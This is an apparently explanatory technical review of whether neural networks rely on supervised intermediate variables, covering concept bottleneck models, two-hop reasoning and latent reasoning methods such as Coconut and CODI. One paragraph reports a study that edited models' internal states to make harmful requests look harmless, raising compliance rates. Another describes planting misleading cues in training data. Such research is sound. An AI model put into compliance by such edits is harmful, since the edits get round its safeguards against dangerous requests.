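Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried a cheaper way to discourage reliance on the second route. Their model, CREAM, loses its whole sidechannel with probability p at each training step, so the predictor often has to manage with the concepts alone. On average, training minimises

p·L(concepts only) + (1−p)·L(concepts and sidechannel)

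This improves the concept route but does not penalize the model for using the sidechannel when it is present. A model would therefore probably keep using a helpful sidechannel, even at a high p.

On one task, CREAM's sidechannel added information rather than repeating the concepts. The task is to sort pictures of clothing into ten categories using eight concepts that can't, for instance, tell a T-shirt from a pullover. CREAM reached about 57% without a sidechannel. With one, it matched an ordinary network at about 92%, even when p was close to 1 and the sidechannel was almost always missing during training. The sidechannel varied most for the categories that the concepts couldn't separate and hardly at all for trousers, which the concepts identify on their own.

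Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance by dividing the credit for the model's performance between the two routes. Each route's credit is the average of what it contributes alone and what it adds to the other. They recommend keeping the concepts' share above one half. If each route could supply the complete answer alone, each would get exactly half the credit, and the model would not meet the threshold.

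By this measure, dropout makes a large difference. On bird photographs, accuracy stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts. With p = 0.8, the concepts kept more than half the credit even when only about a tenth of them were left, whereas with p = 0.1 they no longer had more than half once about 40% were removed. Debot and Marra tried the same kind of dropout on their Concept Residual Model and found that it raised the Sidechannel Independence Score only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. Their own penalty raised the score further, which makes sense because it acts directly on the disagreement.

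There is less evidence on whether a narrow sidechannel helps. Kalampalikis and colleagues chose the width in the same search as their other settings and didn't vary it separately. In the selected models, the sidechannel had 20 inputs for the clothing task above, 200 for birds and 5 for deciding whether a celebrity was smiling. Narrowing it may not help much, because a single number is enough to carry a yes-or-no answer. In the smiling task, the sidechannel's one output was the same for every image, so the answer depended only on the concepts. The network may have stopped using a route it didn't need, but units of this type can also get stuck at zero by accident.

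### Reading more than the label

Even without a sidechannel, unlabelled information can reach the answer through the concepts themselves. Researchers call this *leakage*. A *hard* concept is 0 or 1, while a *soft* concept can take any value between them. If a network scores pullovers 0.95 for "top" and T-shirts 0.99, both count as tops, but the predictor can still tell them apart.

On the clothing task, the best classifier that Kalampalikis and colleagues could train on the true concepts reached 60%. An ordinary bottleneck model with soft concepts reached about 91%, so around 31 points came from something other than the meaning of the labels. When they replaced the model's concept values with the correct ones, its accuracy fell to the level of the classifier trained on the true concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score would not detect this, since a model with no sidechannel scores 100%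 by definition. Debot and Marra avoided the problem by rounding their concepts to 0 or 1.

The arithmetic network can also leak c through its supervised state. Suppose the state holds a+b+0.01c instead of a+b, and the rest of the network computes the answer from this number alone by multiplying the whole part by the digits after the decimal point. For a = 2, b = 3 and c = 2, the state is 5.02. The probe's reading is off by only 0.02, and the answer, 5·2 = 10, is correct. Setting the state to zero makes the answer wrong, so a removal test would count this as reuse.

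A swap can also miss the leak. If the donor has a = 4, b = 5 and the same c, the state becomes 9.02 and the answer 18, just as it would if the network reused the sum without a leak. A donor with the same sum but a different c reveals the leak. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 3, the state becomes 5.03 and the answer changes from 10 to 15, although the supervised variable hasn't changed. Setting the state to exactly 9 also reveals the leak, because there are no decimals left to read and the answer becomes 0.

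*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as information that learned concepts carry about the answer, or about one another, beyond what the true concepts carry. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it. Two models that differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on answers. When the researchers replaced the learned concepts with true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, but the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 points short.

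Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments but never to zero, and when λ exceeded about 10, the models either learned the task poorly or began to leak more. Rounding the concepts and preventing the answer loss from affecting them is more reliable, but the answer loss then can't improve the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues found another option that kept the concepts soft, which was to let each clothing category depend only on the concepts relevant to it. Accuracy without the sidechannel then stayed at about 57%, below the 60% ceiling, whereas it rose as high as 90% when every concept was connected to every category.

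### From separate routes to a language model

Debot and Marra worked only with images and name language as a direction for future work. The main obstacle is that a language model has no sidechannel to switch off. Suppose a model is asked which country a novel's author comes from, and an auxiliary loss trains one hidden state to hold the author's name. Later layers can still use the rest of that state, the states at other words and the question itself. Some of these carry information the second step needs, such as that the question asks for a country. Fixing them all at an average would be like cutting c along with the other routes from a and b, so a researcher would first have to decide which parts count as the sidechannel.

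The lesson of the XOR case is easier to apply here. If the components that look up countries can't use the name in the form stored in the state, the model will need another route to the answer, no matter how accurately a probe can read the name.

Leakage is probably a bigger problem in language models than in concept models. A soft concept is one number, while a hidden state has thousands, and the auxiliary loss constrains only what the probe reads. Swapping the whole state between two questions therefore transfers much more than the author's name. The control from the arithmetic example also works here. If the donor state comes from a question about a different novel by the same author, the answer should stay the same.

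## Two-step questions with a supervised linking fact

"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-step question. To answer it, a language model needs the *linking fact*, that Russ is married to Hay, and then the fact that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A model that writes out its reasoning can write the name Hay and then use it from the text, but a model that must answer immediately has to do both steps in a single *forward pass*, one trip through its layers. It has to find Hay in some layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one.

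Hay is the intermediate value, as a+b was in the arithmetic network. A shortcut would be to memorise that this question goes with "Showing".

### Supervising the spouse's name

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models on two-step questions about invented people, so that no model could have seen the answers before. They made up 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and a birth city. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both single facts and the two-step question, answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for testing. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training data came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

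After ordinary fine-tuning, four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, had learned the single facts and could usually combine the held-out ones when they wrote out their reasoning. Without doing so, their accuracy stayed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure loss, it was about the same on the correct held-out answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

They then added an auxiliary loss to Llama 3 8B, applied to the state that block 10 of 32 outputs at the last word of the phrase describing the spouse. They tried two forms of this loss. One converted the state into a score for every word in the model's output vocabulary and used the cross-entropy for the spouse's name, with a weight λ of 0.01. The other used the cosine similarity between the state and the name's *embedding*, the vector that represents the name when it enters the model, with a weight of 0.1. The block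 and both weights were the best settings from their searches.

The auxiliary loss reached zero on the training questions, but accuracy on the held-out questions stayed at chance. The supervised state did not generalise either. On the held-out questions, its cross-entropy was about 10 and its similarity about 0.2, which Balesni and colleagues describe as close to chance. For comparison, a state that gave equal probability to 693 names would have a cross-entropy of about 6.5.

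The variable was missing on the questions that the model failed, so this result does not show a model ignoring a variable it had been trained to hold. The auxiliary loss had taught block 10 the spouses in 450 questions without teaching it how to find a spouse in general. The model could name Russ's spouse when asked directly, so it had stored the fact somewhere, perhaps in layers after block 10.

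The 450 training questions would make a better test of reuse, because the state held the right name for those questions. The model could have memorised the answers, though, so correct answers alone would not show reuse. One could distinguish reuse from memorisation by putting another person's spouse into block 10 and checking whether the city changed to match.

Balesni and colleagues point out that their auxiliary loss rewards the model for finding the linking fact, but not for using it in the second lookup.

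### A name as output and a name as input

They suggest an explanation for why the model fails when it doesn't write out its reasoning. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to look up a city from the word "Hay" in the text. To answer a two-step question without writing "Hay", the model must use the first state for the lookup, but a state learned for outputting a name may not work as the input to a lookup. We can call this the *mismatch hypothesis*. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model can then look up the city from the word "Hay" in the text, as it learned to do.

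If the hypothesis is right, neither auxiliary loss was well designed for reuse. The cross-entropy loss pushes the state towards the form used to output a name. The similarity loss pushes it towards the form names have when they enter the first layer, but the next layer to use the state is the eleventh.

Another experiment by Balesni and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts involving real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions, roughly a third of what it would have answered if it had always combined the facts it could recall. Evidently, a state trained to output "Scala" could sometimes serve as the input to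 a second lookup. They found this surprising and did not explain it.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the mismatch more directly. They trained small transformers on single facts only, then took the state a model formed after "Russ, spouse" and put it in place of the word "Hay" in "Hay, birth city". The models completely failed to produce the city. The researchers then added an *identity bridge*, a set of training examples that map each linking entity to itself, so that the input "Hay" has the output "Hay". With these examples, models answered nearly all two-step questions in the simplest version of the task, although they had never trained on any.

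This looks like strong support for the mismatch hypothesis, but the models mostly weren't taking two steps. Lin and colleagues traced the improvement to a direct association between the first entity and the answer. Their simplest model has no second step at all. Each input word adds a fixed set of scores to the possible outputs, and the highest total wins. With made-up numbers, it could work like this:

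| Input | Hay | Showing | Any other city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| spouse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| birth city | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Russ, spouse | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Russ, spouse, birth city | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The model answers both questions correctly, and the second answer depends on the single point that "Russ" gives to Showing. No training example requires that point. It arises because gradient descent favours score tables whose rows share structure. The birthplace fact makes the row for "Hay" favour Showing, and the identity bridge makes it favour Hay as well. The row for "Russ" also has to favour Hay, so the simplest table gives the "Russ" row some of the preference for Showing too. Without the bridge, the two rows have nothing in common, so "Russ" gives Showing no extra point and every city ties at 4. Lin and colleagues proved for this model that training succeeds with the bridge and fails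 without it.

GPT-2-style transformers produced similar score patterns, and their accuracy, like the simple model's, fell as each person had more relations. When the researchers kept only a fraction of the identity examples, accuracy was close to that fraction, so the models had not learned a general way to turn outputs into inputs.

Fine-tuned language models showed signs of the same shortcut. Lin and colleagues took a question about the birthplace of a novel's author and removed the author, so that the prompt said the novel "was born in the city of". Fine-tuning still made the right city more probable. A swap test on the author's name might therefore find a bypass in a model that answers correctly. Anthropic researchers also found both kinds of route in a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

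Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights improved accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The state after "Russ, spouse" also moved closer to the state for "Hay", which fits the argument that weight decay favours shared computation. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances and is therefore weaker evidence than a swap test would be.

### Linking facts that arrive too late

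The name could also be usable but appear in too late a layer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this in six models from the Llama and Pythia families, using real facts, for example that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They read a state by inserting it into a second prompt and prompting the model to describe what it holds. They could often recover John Lennon from early-layer states at the words that describe him, while Yoko Ono appeared at the end of the question, mostly in later layers.

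In four of the six models, the linking entity first appeared at a later layer, on average, for questions the model failed despite having both single facts than for questions it answered correctly. The gap was largest in Llama 3 8B, where the average was layer 11.9 for the failures and 8.9 for the successes.

To give the model more computation, the researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This range is an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because the researchers tried many pairs and counted a question as solved if any pair worked. Since the copying added no new facts, the result still shows that many failures came from which layer held the information.

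Later results suggest that lateness is only part of the explanation. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the facts about spouses only into layers 0 to 12 and the facts about birthplaces only into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed at chance. They reasoned that if order were the only obstacle, a model trained the ordinary way should already answer about half the questions by luck. Lin and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Liu and colleagues, who found that the final answer can become readable in an earlier layer than the linking entity.

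### Storing the second fact twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) proposed a different obstacle in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and on two-step questions built from 95% of those facts, with 7.2 questions for every fact in that 95%.

The set-up contains something very like an auxiliary loss. In this kind of transformer, a word's states depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the states after "Russ, spouse" are the same whether the input ends there or continues with "birth city". Training on the single fact teaches the model to output "Hay" at that point, which also supervises the linking fact inside the two-step question.

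The model got its training questions right after about 14,000 steps, when it could answer at most 9.2% of new ones. From then on, the linking entity was prominent in the fifth layer. But at first, swapping in that layer's state from a question with a different first relation hardly affected the answer. The model had memorised the answers and was not using the linking fact, even though it represented it. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all new questions built from the same group of facts, and the swap had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer, even if the new answer didn't match the question the swapped state came from, so their measure is less strict than it could be. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of a network learning to reuse an intermediate variable that it had bypassed. Stronger weight decay made the transition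 faster.

They explain it by counting stored facts. Memorising requires the 38,000 facts in the group plus 273,600 two-step answers, or 311,600 in all. The two-step method requires at most 76,000, because the facts are stored once in the lower layers and again in the upper layers, where the second lookup happens. The two-step method has no such advantage with Balesni and colleagues' data, because each spouse appears in only one two-step question. For the 450 training triplets, memorising takes 900 facts and 450 answers, and the two-step method takes 900 facts and 450 second copies, so both total 1,350. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not have favoured the two-step method enough for the model to learn it. They also trained for a single pass with no weight decay.

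The need for a second copy also explains why reuse fails on some questions. Wang and colleagues' model never correctly answered questions built from the remaining 5% of facts, even after 2 million training steps, although its fifth layer held the right linking entity. It had learned those facts only as single facts, so training had not led it to store them in the upper layers. To compare two people's ages, the model could look up both in the same layers, and it succeeded with facts it had never used in a comparison. When the first four layers shared their weights with the last four, the model also had some success on the two-step questions it had failed, but it learned much more slowly.

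Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and separated the two steps. In the table, "practised" facts are those that appeared in two-step training questions. The last column gives the results for a *looped* model, which runs the same four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect eventually | 100% |
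| Not practised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

Only the second fact had to be practised. To check that the ordinary model used the linking entity, Zhang and colleagues replaced its fifth-layer state with one for the same entity reached through a different fact, such as Hay identified as somebody's sister. As training went on, the model kept its answer more often after this replacement, in step with its accuracy on new questions. Adding noise to the state damaged the answer, so the answer did depend on it. This is much better evidence of reuse than reading out the name, because the replacement shared little with the original except the entity.

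They suggest that training on single facts leaves the upper layers too little to learn. By the fifth layer, the state after "Hay, birth city" already holds Showing, and the layers above only have to turn that into an output. Those layers are never trained to find Showing from a state that holds Hay. To test this, the researchers froze the lower layers and trained the upper ones on the facts they had not been trained to retrieve, presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially without any further two-step examples.

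This changes the mismatch hypothesis somewhat. The linking entities' states were good enough once the later layers had learned to use them, so the problem was at least partly in the layers that read them. Looping instead solves the problem by making the state resemble an ordinary input, which the shared layers can already process. The cosine similarity between the linking entity's state in the fifth layer and its state as a word in the first layer was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. On real facts in ordinary language, the looped GPT-style model still correctly answered 79% of questions with an unpractised second fact and 66% of those with neither fact practised.

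The same explanation might apply to the Scala result. Text about programming languages often mentions a language and its creator indirectly, so pretraining could have stored those facts in later layers too. It could not have done this for an invented spouse, who doesn't appear in the pretraining text.

Reuse and grokking are less closely connected than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers with shared weights and found that they follow the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. It also found that grokking and the two-step method can each appear without the other.

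A linear probe can therefore understate how many weights a network needs to reuse a supervised variable. The earlier calculation assumed that one weight could read h. A later layer may be able to read "Hay" just as easily, but it still needs its own copy of the fact about where Hay was born.

### Training the answer to follow the state

Balesni and colleagues suggest an auxiliary loss that would reward the network for using the linking fact. It would maximise the gradient of the final answer with respect to the state that holds the fact. This gradient measures how much the answer would change if the state changed slightly. They did not try this because it requires differentiating a gradient, which is difficult when training is spread over many processors.

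The arithmetic network shows another difficulty, which is that making the gradient as large as possible overshoots full reuse. In the mixed network, y = (w·h + (1−w)·g)·c, the gradient with respect to h is w·c. It is zero in the parallel network (w = 0) and c under full reuse (w = 1), but it keeps growing as w rises above 1. At w = 2 and c = 2, changing h from 5 to 9 moves the answer to 26, whereas full reuse would give 18. The loss would therefore need a target value for the gradient.

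*Interchange intervention training*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, provides that target by making the swap test part of training. The researcher writes the intended computation as a small program and chooses which part of the network should hold each variable. Each training step makes the same swap in the network and the program, then trains the network to match the program's output.

In the mixed network with w = ½, swapping h from 5 to 9 gives 14, while the program gives 18. The squared error is (8w − 8)², which here equals 16 and has a slope of −64 with respect to w. Unlike the ordinary losses, which are flat along w, this loss pushes w up to 1, where the error is zero.

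Geiger and colleagues' network for logical AND failed six of its 32 swaps, and one gradient step fixed all six without changing the network's ordinary answers. The network has two hidden units, one for each input, and answers "true" when their sum minus 1 is positive. The first unit is 0.45 on (true, false) and the second is 0.5 on (false, true), and the network correctly answers "false" to both. One failed swap puts the first unit's value from (true, false) into a run on (false, true). The program then holds "true" for both variables and answers "true", but the network's total is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so it answers "false". The gradient step raises the main weight into each unit by about 0.05, raises the output weights slightly and changes the constant from −1 to −0.95. The same swap then gives about 0.13, so the network answers "true".

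The method was also tested on three larger tasks. In one, a network saw four handwritten digits, and the value of the top-left digit determined which of the others it should report. The others involved following written commands in a grid world and judging the logical relation between two sentences. Networks trained with swaps followed the intended program more closely than networks given ordinary auxiliary tasks or extra training data, and they generalised better in all three tasks. If the swap loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the network is guaranteed to respond to these swaps as the program does, but the loss rarely reaches zero in practice. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), a later application to people with type 1 diabetes, notes that it also matters where in the network each variable is placed.

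For the question about Russ, a swap would replace Hay with another person's spouse and train the model to answer with that spouse's birthplace. A model that had memorised "Showing" would get this wrong, so its later layers would have to learn to look up cities from the supervised state. But swap training can teach this second step only if the state already holds a name. The state didn't hold one in Balesni and colleagues' held-out questions, so the auxiliary loss would first have to teach the model to find spouses it had not been drilled on.

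## Latent reasoning steps with weak and strong supervision

A model that has written the name "Hay" can look up Hay's birthplace from the written word. But writing out reasoning is slow, because the model needs a forward pass for every word. *Latent reasoning* keeps some of the extra passes and drops the words. At the end of a pass, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, where the vector for a written word would normally go. It does this a few times, often six, and then writes its answer. The vectors it feeds back are *latent tokens*. (Some vision-language models use latent tokens to stand for images.)

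Feeding a state back also gives every layer another chance to use it, so a linking fact that appears in a late layer can still be used. But the answer doesn't have to depend on the latent tokens. The model can still attend to the question while it writes its answer, so it could fill the latent tokens with correct intermediate results and work out the answer separately.

### What each loss is applied to

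Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, compared four training methods. All four train the model on the final answer, and all use written reasoning as a guide, but they apply it in different places:

| Method | What the model learns to match, besides the answer | Where the loss applies |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The reasoning steps that are still in words | Text after the latent tokens |
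| CODI | The hidden state it reaches after written reasoning | The point just before the answer |
| SIM-CoT | The written step that each latent token replaces | Every latent token |
| CoLaR | The average of several consecutive token vectors | Every latent token |

Coconut trains a model in stages. The model first writes out all its reasoning, and each later stage replaces more of the written steps with latent tokens. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the latent tokens improve only to the extent that this text depends on them.

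CODI trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher generates written reasoning before answering, while the student uses latent tokens instead. An extra loss moves the student's hidden state just before the answer closer to the teacher's. That hidden state can depend directly on the question as well as on the latent tokens, so the student could match the teacher without using the latent tokens.

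SIM-CoT adds a loss to Coconut or CODI that requires a decoder to reconstruct each written reasoning step from the corresponding latent token. This makes each step a supervised variable in the usual sense. CoLaR divides the written reasoning into groups of tokens, averages the vectors in each group and trains the latent tokens to match the averages.

Cui and colleagues describe the supervision in Coconut and CODI as weak and that in SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strong.

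### Removing the latent tokens

They trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with each method on two datasets. GSM8K-Aug is an enlarged collection of school maths problems. ProsQA consists of two-choice logic puzzles about invented categories. After training, they varied the number of latent tokens.

On the maths problems, accuracy generally rose with more latent tokens, but the Llama model trained with CODI still got about 30% right with none, compared with 56% normally. On ProsQA, removing every latent token hardly changed the accuracy of Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT. Without latent tokens, however, CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on the maths problems and to about 50% on ProsQA, the level expected from guessing.

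In a second test, they added random noise to the latent representation just before the model answered. For comparison, they did the same to the last token of ordinary written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the noise:

| Method | Maths, GPT-2 | Maths, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34 → 4 | 37 → 21 | 98 → 89 | 99 → 99 |
| CODI | 44 → 9 | 56 → 27 | 81 → 81 | 100 → 100 |
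| SIM-CoT | 42 → 7 | 56 → 10 | 81 → 76 | 100 → 98 |
| CoLaR | 18 → 3 | 25 → 3 | 78 → 47 | 98 → 61 |
| Written reasoning | 44 → 0 | 62 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 91 → 0 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension. GPT-2's states have 768 dimensions, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 100·√768, or 2,770, which is more than 110 times the average latent token's length of 24. For Llama, the noise is about 100 times as long as the average latent token.

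Noise on this scale can disrupt how a model produces its answer, as well as remove information. This evidently happened with written reasoning, where the models got almost no ProsQA puzzles right after the noise, although a model that had only lost its reasoning could still get half of them right by guessing. A collapse in accuracy under this noise is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the value in its latent tokens, while accuracy that survives the noise is much better evidence of a bypass. CoLaR's ProsQA results are also informative, because its accuracy fell roughly to the level of guessing both with noise and with no latent tokens.

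### Does stronger supervision prevent the bypass?

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. The CoLaR results support this, but the SIM-CoT results support it only in part. Cui and colleagues tested the version of SIM-CoT that adds its decoder loss to CODI, so comparing it with plain CODI nearly isolates the effect of the supervision, though their listed settings give SIM-CoT 40 passes through the data and CODI 20. On the maths problems with Llama, the decoder loss makes a clear difference. Both methods start at 56%, but noise reduces CODI to 27% and SIM-CoT to 10%. In the other three comparisons, SIM-CoT ends up only about two to five points below CODI.

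With Llama, SIM-CoT still answers 98% of ProsQA questions correctly after the noise is added. Its training loss required every latent token to hold a reasoning step, yet the answer hardly depended on those tokens. If they did hold the steps, this is as clear an example of a model bypassing supervised variables as any in the study.

The ranking by supervision strength also fails for GPT-2 on the maths problems. With the noise added, weakly supervised Coconut keeps 11% of its normal accuracy, less than CoLaR (15%) or SIM-CoT (17%).

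CoLaR differs from the other methods in more than the strength of its supervision. Its latent tokens approximate averages of token vectors, and their number normally varies between problems. It is also much less accurate on the maths problems (25% with Llama, compared with 56% for CODI). Any of these differences could affect how much the answer depends on the latent tokens.

Another experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that the key factor is when the model learns to predict the answer. They changed Coconut's training on ProsQA in two ways. Later stages kept using examples from earlier ones, and in the early stages the loss after the latent tokens covered only the next reasoning step, not the rest of the reasoning or the answer. With only one of these changes, GPT-2 still got about 94 to 95% right after the noise. With both, the noise cut its accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%.

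Neither change puts a loss on the latent tokens, so the supervision is still weak by the study's definition. The result fits the two-route model of learning, in which delaying the answer loss until h is accurate makes the network rely more on h. Coconut normally trains the answer at every stage, which gives a direct route from question to answer plenty of time to form. But 4.4% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the noise must have disrupted the output here too. Swapping latent tokens between puzzles would be a better test of whether the answer follows their contents.

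Cui and colleagues also argue that strong supervision has a drawback, because it reduces the variety of a model's reasoning. Coconut's developers had suggested that one latent token could hold several possible next steps, letting the model explore them all at once. To test this, Cui and colleagues let a modified Coconut model take some steps as latent tokens and sampled the rest of its reasoning as text 100 times. After one latent token, the samples contained an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one written step. The average rose to 20.4 after two latent tokens and then fell to 15.8 after five, whereas in a full search it would have kept rising. In GPT-2, the strongly supervised CoLaR produced an average of 3.2 different final answers, compared with 15.8 for Coconut. But in Llama, CoLaR produced 7.6 and the weakly supervised CODI 6.4, so strong supervision doesn't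 consistently reduce variety.

### Why ProsQA puzzles need so little reasoning

A ProsQA puzzle can sometimes be solved without the intended chain of steps. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the question is whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The intended solution follows four facts: Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus, and every terpus is a gerpus. But it is quicker to rule out "boompus". Only two facts lead to it: Tom is a boompus, and every storpus is a boompus. Tom is the only storpus in the puzzle, so Eva must be a gerpus, and a solver can reach this answer without working out that she is a jompus or a terpus. Nobody has shown that the models use this shortcut, but it is available to them.

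Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same bypass without using noise. They trained GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut, and it answered 99.0% of puzzles correctly with six latent tokens and 96.6% with none. Even without latent tokens, it did better than a version trained to write out its reasoning, which scored 85.3%.

They also converted the latent tokens into scores for the categories in each puzzle. The final answer had the highest score from the start, and the ranking hardly changed from one latent token to the next. In the model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category scored highest during the early steps, and the final answer did so only at the end. The Coconut model seems to have computed the answer in its first pass and then copied it through the later latent tokens.

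This failure differs from SIM-CoT's. Nothing in Coconut's training made the latent tokens hold the intermediate categories, and they mostly did not. The result shows that a weak loss may not create a useful intermediate variable, but not whether a network would use one if it had one.

Depth seems to affect whether models need their latent tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified version of the task:

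| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent tokens | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without latent tokens | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

They conclude that models with too much capacity are more likely to learn shortcuts. This is plausible, since a two-layer model has little capacity to follow a long chain in a single pass, while a deeper one might manage without the extra passes. But the twelve-layer model got only 61.6% right even with its latent tokens, so it had largely failed to learn the task. The very low scores without latent tokens may also be partly due to training, which taught the models to name the first item on the path after one latent token, the second after two, and so on. Without latent tokens, a model might therefore name an early item even if it could have found the answer.

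### Swaps and planted cues in Coconut

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut on four larger models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then replaced its reasoning with what it had produced for a different question. The swap lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing, but changed it by less than four points in every model when they used latent tokens.

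Accuracy alone understates the latent tokens' influence. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, but the swap changed 17.9% of its answers, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In the other three models, the swap changed 8 to 23% of answers. With written reasoning, it changed 53 to 75%.

The choice of test also makes a bypass more likely. The researchers trained these models on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles similar to ProsQA, but tested them on general knowledge. The latent tokens may have had nothing to contribute to a question about history or law. A swap between two logic puzzles would have tested the tokens on the task they were trained for.

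Zhang and colleagues also edited the models' internal states to make harmful requests look harmless, and counted how often the models then complied. In Llama 3 8B, this worked 50% of the time when they edited the written reasoning and 5% when they edited the latent tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were much closer, at about 12% and 10%. This comparison is weak evidence about whether latent tokens hold intermediate results, since a latent token could hold a partial sum without affecting whether the model refuses a request. Written reasoning is also usually much longer than five tokens, so there are more places to edit it.

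In another set of experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and planted a misleading cue by adding to each training question a passage related to the correct answer. The trained model got nearly every question right when the passage pointed to the correct answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost none when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. When trained without the planted passages, the model scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

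After the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, the model followed misleading passages in about 20% of cases. Once later rounds introduced latent tokens, it followed them in nearly all cases. Zhang and colleagues infer that latent tokens encourage shortcuts. But they compared training with and without the cues, not latent and written reasoning over the same number of rounds, so a model that kept reasoning in words might also have learned to follow the passages.

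### Intermediate results that CODI does use

Although CODI's supervision is weak, there is good evidence that its latent tokens affect the answer on some problems. In an informal experiment, researchers trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it three-step maths problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The researchers could read the first intermediate result from the third of the six latent tokens and the second from the fifth.

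They then replaced these latent tokens with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when the other problems had the same intermediate result, but it fell when they had a different one. Replacing the fifth latent token also changed the answer to the one the new value implied far more often than a random vector did, though the rate was not very high.

The researchers also tried a version of the cut. They averaged out the numbers in the question, which left the model almost unable to answer, and then restored the latent tokens. Accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent tokens from other problems with the same intermediate results worked as well as the originals. In the recruiting example, the last step only adds 8 and 16, so a model that relied entirely on its latent tokens could in principle have recovered nearly all its accuracy. The partial recovery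 suggests a mixed network, although averaging out the numbers may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

A comparison of accuracy supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the same model to answer both directly and with latent tokens, so it had practised working without them. On GSM8K it scored 36.7% directly and 41.6% with latent tokens. On another set of arithmetic problems, latent tokens raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%, and on common-sense questions they made no difference. A model that has never practised answering directly, like those of Cui and colleagues, could lose more accuracy when its latent tokens are removed than it would if it had practised.

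Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on a task where each new state is the previous state times the next input, plus 1, modulo 50. With two steps, a three-layer transformer computes s₂ = x₁·x₂ + 1 and then s₃ = s₂·x₃ + 1. Liang and Pan could read s₂ from all six latent tokens. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the latent tokens and the markers on either side of them, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

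They also ran the model with a wrong x₂ and restored the correct internal states at one position at a time. Restoring the states at the marker just before the latent tokens could recover every correct answer, and restoring them at the first latent token could recover about 80%. Restoring them at the later latent tokens had no effect, although s₂ was just as readable there. By then the wrong value was already in the earlier latent tokens, where the answer position could read it.

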